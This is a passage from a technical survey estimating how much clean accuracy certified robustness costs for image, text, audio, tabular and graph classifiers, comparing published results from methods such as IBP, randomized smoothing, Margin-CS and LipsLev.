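| 4 | 63% | 73% |
| 6 | 58% | 81% |

A deployed system has no access to an image's true class, so if it requires a larger radius for some classes, it has to choose the radius from the predicted label.

#### Who pays for the protected class

Average accuracy can also rise while a remedy for one class harms another. Compared with MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii for all classes alike, Margin-CS cut the clean error on cats from 40.1% to 11.1% and had higher overall accuracy. But the share of dogs that it labelled "cat" rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and accuracy on dogs fell from 69.0% to 46.5%, which is lower than MACER's accuracy on cats. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the cost matrix gave mistakes on dogs no weight, but Margin-CS fails if the aim is to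 raise the accuracy of the worst class.

On the skin lesions, Margin-CS raised the share of malignant cases recognized from 15.0% to 41.3% and slightly raised overall accuracy. On ImageNet, protecting street signs, one of the 1,000 classes, raised certified accuracy on that class from 66% with MACER to 84% but lowered overall accuracy by 5.1 points.

Jin and colleagues try to improve the worst class without choosing it in advance. They tabulate how often the network confuses each pair of classes and compute the table's largest eigenvalue, which is high when mistakes are concentrated in a few classes. They then fine-tune the network with extra weight on the confusions that raise the eigenvalue most. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, certified accuracy in the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, while the average stayed at 60.0%. Four earlier methods for evening out classes, including reweighting,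 raised the worst class to at most 36%. The ten-point gain amounts to only five images, but the worst class also improved at the other noise levels and radii where its certified accuracy started above zero, and the average rarely fell by more than a fraction of a point.

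## Estimating the cost for text, audio, tabular and graph models

A radius in brightness levels doesn't apply to a sentence or a citation network, so other kinds of data need their own definition of a small change. The loss in clean accuracy is still the difference between a model trained normally and the same model trained for certification. In published comparisons, it ranges from 0 to 26 percentage points.

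### Text: replacing words

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) considers an attacker who can replace every word of a text at once, each with one of up to eight similar words. The median number of possible versions of a film review from the IMDB dataset is then 10³¹, too many to check one by one.

The text models were certified with IBP, which needs an interval for every input number. A text model represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector. At each position in the vector, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value found there in the vectors of the word and its allowed substitutes.

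The synonym set determines the size of the perturbation region, as ε does for images. If a word's vector has the value 0.2 in one position and its two substitutes have 0.1 and 0.35, the interval is 0.25 wide. Adding a third substitute with the value 0.9 widens it to 0.8, so one distant synonym can widen the interval more than several close ones. The box formed by these intervals also contains vectors that belong to no word. To keep the box small, Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer that transforms the word vectors before the intervals are computed. Without that layer, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB.

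The table compares normal and certified training. Clean accuracy is in percent, and the attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for damaging substitutions. Each example in SNLI is a pair of sentences. The model predicts whether the first implies the second, and the attacker could change only the second.

| Task and model | Training | Clean | Attack accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
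| IMDB, convolutional | normal | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | normal | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | IBP | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Certified training lowers accuracy by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI. At least part of the IMDB loss seems to come from over-regularization. The certified network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normal network got right on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The gap between attack and certified accuracy is also below one point. Jia and colleagues trained against all the neighbouring words but, at test time, allowed only substitutions that a language model rated plausible, so the networks lost accuracy to protection that the test didn't require.

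Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, which would automatically make the model robust. But neighbours have neighbours of their own, so this would give the same vector to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that separates the one-word reviews "good" and "bad" has to change its label somewhere along the chain of neighbours between them, and it can't be robust there. Longer reviews contain other evidence, so the problem is less severe for them.

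### Limiting the number of changes

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limited the attacker to a few changes per text. The attacker could replace words with synonyms from a paraphrase database, or characters with typos that hit a neighbouring key, with one possible typo per character.

Huang and colleagues account for this limit by listing all the texts with a single change and multiplying each one's displacement from the original by the number of changes allowed. Separate intervals for each word would lose the limit, because they would include texts in which every word has changed. If three changes displace the input by v₁, v₂ and v₃, the total displacement is the average of 3v₁, 3v₂ and 3v₃, so it lies inside the region spanned by the scaled single changes. The program computes the first layer's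 bounds from that region and uses ordinary IBP for the later layers.

The limit also sometimes leaves few enough altered texts to check them all, which gives the exact robust accuracy. This is rarely possible for images. The next table gives clean, attack and exact robust accuracy in percent for shallow convolutional networks on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a set of news articles in four topics.

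| Task | Normal training | Adversarial training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| SST, up to 3 typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

IBP training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points for synonyms, 5.6 for typos on SST and 1.9 for typos on AG News. Adversarial training lowers it by at most 0.8 points. But on SST typos, the adversarially trained network has 74.9% accuracy under attack and only 25.8% robust accuracy. Using it as the midpoint between normal and certified training would overstate its robustness and wrongly attribute nearly all of the accuracy loss to certification. The attack flips symbols according to the gradient, which is a poor way to search a discrete set, so attack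 accuracy for text models isn't reliable without an exhaustive check on at least a sample of inputs.

Protecting a model against a fixed number of word changes gets easier as texts get longer. If a model averages its word vectors and 3 words out of 100 can change, the average moves by at most 3% of the largest possible change to one word. Length doesn't help in this way if every word can change. Text length probably explains part of the difference between AG News and SST, since AG News texts average roughly 240 characters and SST sentences about 100.

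### Smoothing for text

Randomized smoothing for text replaces Gaussian noise with random edits. One version swaps words for random synonyms and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions. It works with any network, including transformers, whereas IBP works poorly on deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT, a pretrained transformer, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

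Smoothing can also lower clean accuracy. The same paper reports that clean accuracy with SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, fell from 96% to 82% as it gained some robustness. It attributes the drop to SAFER's random substitutions, which link many unrelated words, much like the chain from "good" to "bad". These figures come from a competitor and describe one end of a tradeoff curve, so they may overstate what a well-tuned SAFER would lose. The paper's own method, CISS, certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than Jia and colleagues' 74.2%, but the models and the synonym sets may differ.

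Another version deletes characters or words at random, which can also certify against insertions and deletions. Suppose the noise deletes each symbol with probability p and the attacker replaces r symbols. With probability pʳ, the noise deletes all r of them, leaving the same text as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. If the label has 99% of the votes, certifying three replacements requires p³ to exceed 0.51, so the noise must delete about 80% of the text. Certifying six requires deleting about 90%. A classifier given a fifth of the characters will usually be less accurate than one given all of them, and this loss comes from the noise rather than the proof.

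### Certificates for edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It describes typos and deliberate misspellings better than a list of neighbouring keys, but it allows many more changes. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports up to 33,742 altered versions of one sentence in SST-2, the two-class form of SST, after a single edit, compared with at most 206 for neighbouring-key typos.

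LipsLev is the text counterpart of a 1-Lipschitz image network. It measures changes inside the network with a distance that also handles sequences of different lengths, and computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch that distance. Dividing each layer's output by this factor gives a network whose score gap changes by at most 1 per edit. The certified number of edits is the score gap rounded down, so a gap of 2.7 certifies two edits. Certifying a text takes one pass through the network, whereas an exhaustive check of single edits took between 2 and 1,200 seconds per text.

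Enforcing a Lipschitz constant of 1 reduces clean accuracy much more than IBP does. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the normal network had 86.1% to 89.0% clean accuracy, depending on the norm used inside the layers, and the 1-Lipschitz version had 62.8% to 66.6%, a drop of 20 to 26 points. The 1-Lipschitz version's certified accuracy was 7% to 11%. Penalizing the Lipschitz constant instead of enforcing it was no better. Weak penalties left the network accurate but almost impossible to certify, and the strongest produced networks that gave nearly every sentence the same label.

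A classifier that always predicts the most common class is perfectly robust, so its accuracy is a useful baseline for all of these figures. With two classes, it is right on at least half of the test texts. None of the 1-Lipschitz networks reached that level on SST-2 against one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed the networks' exact robust accuracy by exhaustive search and found at most 48.78%, while the certificate proved at most 18.69%. On AG News, the best network has 74.80% clean accuracy and certifies 38.80% of the articles against one edit, but only 13.93% against two, which is below the 25% that a constant classifier guarantees with four classes.

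The results are much better on long documents. On Fake-News, a two-class set of news articles, one network has 98.00% clean accuracy and certifies 91.33% at one edit and 75.33% at two. This comparison used only 50 articles, so the margin of error is large. Within AG News and SST-2, the texts that LipsLev could certify were also longer on average than those it could not.

All of these networks have one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name two obstacles to using the method on transformers: transformers usually group characters into tokens before processing them, and their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. For a user who would otherwise deploy a pretrained transformer, the accuracy loss is therefore larger than the differences between small networks.

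### Audio: which signal the noise goes into

Certificates for audio usually come from smoothing and cover changes with a small ℓ2 length. A recording can be represented as a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure values, or as features computed from it, such as the energy in each frequency band. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a smoothing certificate applies to the space where the noise is added, so the same radius means something different for waveforms than for features.

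Audio feature extraction often takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so a small change in the waveform can cause a large change in the features. Adding 0.000099 to the energy of an almost silent band, at 0.000001, raises its natural logarithm by 4.6, while adding the same amount to a band at 0.01 raises it by 0.01. An attacker could therefore leave a large certified ball in feature space by adding a faint sound to a quiet band. If the threat is a sound played into the recording, the smoothing noise should be added to the waveform.

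Long recordings weaken waveform certificates for the same reason that large images weaken ℓ∞ certificates. Suppose the waveform runs from −1 to 1, with 16,000 values per second, and the noise has σ = 0.01. With 100,000 votes, the largest certifiable ℓ2 radius is 0.038. Spread evenly over one second, this radius allows a change of 0.0003 per value, about ten steps of 16-bit audio. Over ten seconds, it allows about three steps per value.

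Noise also directly reduces recognition accuracy, and results for speaker recognition conflict on how much. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) reports that, unlike with images, training a speaker classifier on stronger noise led to very low test accuracy and very low certified accuracy. Separating speakers by gender before classifying within each group raised certified accuracy. In contrast, *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) fine-tuned a network that was already robust to noise and had been trained on speech with background noise and echoes. The starting network may therefore matter a lot. A quick first estimate of the accuracy loss is how much the existing recognizer's accuracy drops when noise of the intended σ is added to the recordings. Fine-tuning on noisy audio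 should recover some of that loss.

Speech recognition needs one more step because its output is a sentence, not a label. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns the task into a yes-or-no question by setting a threshold on the word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the length of the correct transcript. If 95% of the noisy copies have an error rate below 25%, and σ is 0.01, then more than half of the noisy copies will still be below 25% after any change to the audio with an ℓ2 norm under 0.01 × 1.64 = 0.016. A looser threshold gives a larger radius but a weaker guarantee about the transcript, so a radius is hard to interpret without its threshold.

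### Tabular data: trees that a program can check exactly

Tabular data, such as loan applications, mixes units. A change of 1 is tiny for an income but large for a number of children, so each column needs its own radius. Columns that an attacker can't alter should have a radius of zero.

The usual models are decision trees, which test a series of conditions such as "income is above 50,000", and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. For one tree, exact verification is simple. If the income can change by up to 1,000, only applicants between 49,000 and 51,000 can fall on either side of that threshold. The program finds every leaf (end point of the tree) that an allowed change can reach and checks that they all give the correct label.

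Tree ensembles are harder to certify than single trees because several trees can depend on the same column. Suppose one tree gives +1 when x is above 0.5 and −0.2 otherwise, and another gives −0.5 above 0.5 and +0.5 otherwise. Their sum is 0.5 or 0.3, so it is always positive. Adding each tree's separate worst output gives −0.7, and the proof fails, as it does for IBP when it ignores shared inputs. If each tree has only one split, summing the trees that use the same column before finding the worst case avoids this error. For deeper trees, the exact problem is NP-complete in general, though solvers can often handle ensembles of moderate size.

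Where the check is exact, requiring a proof doesn't reduce accuracy, so the only loss comes from robustness itself. The clean loss should therefore be smaller than for a neural network at a comparable radius. Its size depends on how many rows lie close to the tree's thresholds. Suppose a loan-approval tree can split on one of two features. Splitting on the ratio of debt to income classifies 95% of applicants correctly, but 20% of all applicants are classified correctly and lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can change the result, so robust accuracy is 75%. Splitting on missed payments classifies 92% correctly, and the attacker can't alter those records, so robust accuracy is also 92%. Choosing missed payments lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises robust accuracy by 17 points.

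The loss would be larger without an unalterable column of that quality. The argument for a small loss is therefore strongest for tables with counts, categories and official records, and weak for tables of continuous sensor readings. It also does not establish that trees are accurate enough in the first place, and for photographs they are not. Training the same ensemble twice, once with ordinary splits and once with splits chosen by their worst-case accuracy, would test the argument on a particular table.

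### Graphs: certificates at almost no clean cost

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a citation network, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each paper's attributes record which words it contains. A graph neural network predicts a node's label, such as the paper's topic, from the node's own attributes and those of nearby nodes. An attacker can therefore change the predicted label by altering nearby nodes.

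*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) certifies these networks against changes to the nodes' word attributes, with the edges fixed. The attacker can add or remove up to 12 words in total within two steps of the node being classified, and at most 1% of the vocabulary at any one node. Robust training adds a penalty only for nodes whose proved margin is below a target. The ordinary loss uses the exact network instead of its bounds, which keeps the loss from distorting the predictions.

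| Dataset | Clean, normal | Clean, robust | Nodes certified, normal | Nodes certified, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 67% | 68% | 17% | 76% |
| Cora-ML | 83% | 83% | 54% | 91% |
| PubMed | 86% | 86% | 15% | 63% |

Clean accuracy on the unlabelled nodes didn't fall on any of the three datasets. Training for a larger budget lowered it only slightly, from 68% to 66% on Citeseer when the budget rose from 12 words to 48.

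The certified share includes nodes whose label is stable but wrong. On Cora-ML, the network labels about 85% of all nodes correctly, so between 76% and 85% of nodes are both correct and certified. The robust training also used the unlabelled nodes, though not their labels, so the certified share is weak evidence about nodes that join the graph later. When training left out the unlabelled nodes, the certified share was 74% on Cora-ML and 54% on Citeseer. The certificates also don't cover added citations or links, which an attacker could usually make as easily as changing a word.

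Edges are much harder to protect. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies a class of models against edge changes and reports that robust training maintained or improved clean accuracy. But its guarantees depend on a limit on the number of changes at each node, and become looser when only the total is limited. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) uses smoothing, which works for any graph network, and finds that adding edges is the hardest change to certify. The average node in Cora-ML has about six edges, so a few new edges to nodes of another class can outweigh the original ones.

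Smoothing a graph also requires care with the noise, because most pairs of nodes have no edge. Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, which leaves about 4.5 million unconnected pairs. Flipping every entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability of 10% would add nearly 450,000 false edges, about 50 for every real one. The 2020 method uses different probabilities for additions and deletions. For instance, it adds an edge between an unconnected pair with a probability of 0.00002, which creates about 90 false edges, while deleting 40% of the real ones. For attribute changes, smoothing with noise that deletes 60% of a node's words and adds 1% of the missing ones certified robustness to an average of 10 deletions but only 3.4 additions.

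Clean accuracy differed by at most 2% across the noise levels tested. All of these networks were smoothed, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy smoothing loses. The paper also concludes that none of the graph models it tested were really robust, especially to changes in the edges.

### How the cost depends on the allowed changes

The table lists the pairs of results in which one group trained the same model both normally and for certification, ordered by the loss of clean accuracy. Accuracies are in percent and losses in percentage points. For graphs, the last column gives the range consistent with the published figures.

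| Data and model | Changes covered | Clean, normal | Clean, certified | Loss | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, graph network | 12 words, edges fixed | 67 | 68 | −1 | 47–71 |
| Cora-ML, graph network | 12 words, edges fixed | 83 | 83 | 0 | 76–85 |
| PubMed, graph network | 12 words, edges fixed | 86 | 86 | 0 | 49–63 |
| AG News, characters | 2 neighbouring-key typos | 89.5 | 87.6 | 1.9 | 87.1 |
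| SST, words | 3 synonyms | 84.8 | 81.7 | 3.1 | 76.5 |
| SNLI, words | all words, up to 8 substitutes each | 83 | 79 | 4 | 72.7 |
| SST, characters | 3 neighbouring-key typos | 79.8 | 74.2 | 5.6 | 73.1 |
| IMDB, words | all words, up to 8 substitutes each | 89 | 81 | 8 | 74.2 |
| SST-2, characters | any character edit | 87.2 | 66.6 | 20.6 | 7.2 |

The number of altered inputs is a poor predictor of the loss. Three typos can produce up to 1.4 million versions of an SST sentence, about 40 times as many as a single free edit in SST-2, yet the loss for the free edit is almost four times as large. The loss seems to depend more on how much of the evidence for the label an attacker can reach and on how tight the certificate is. An attacker can reach much more of the evidence in a short sentence than in a long news article. IBP training brought certified accuracy close to attack accuracy, while LipsLev's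 certified accuracy fell far below the robust accuracy that exhaustive search found.

Certifying against more realistic attacks reduces clean accuracy more. The smallest losses in the table come from certificates that assume an attacker leaves a graph's edges alone or makes only typos with neighbouring keys. By far the largest comes from the most realistic certificate, which allows any misspelling. Someone building a system should therefore write down what an attacker could actually do before looking at published losses, and then train the same model against perturbation sets of increasing size, such as one synonym per word, then four, then eight. If the clean loss becomes unacceptable before the set covers the real attacker, a low loss on a smaller set is no reason to deploy the certified model.
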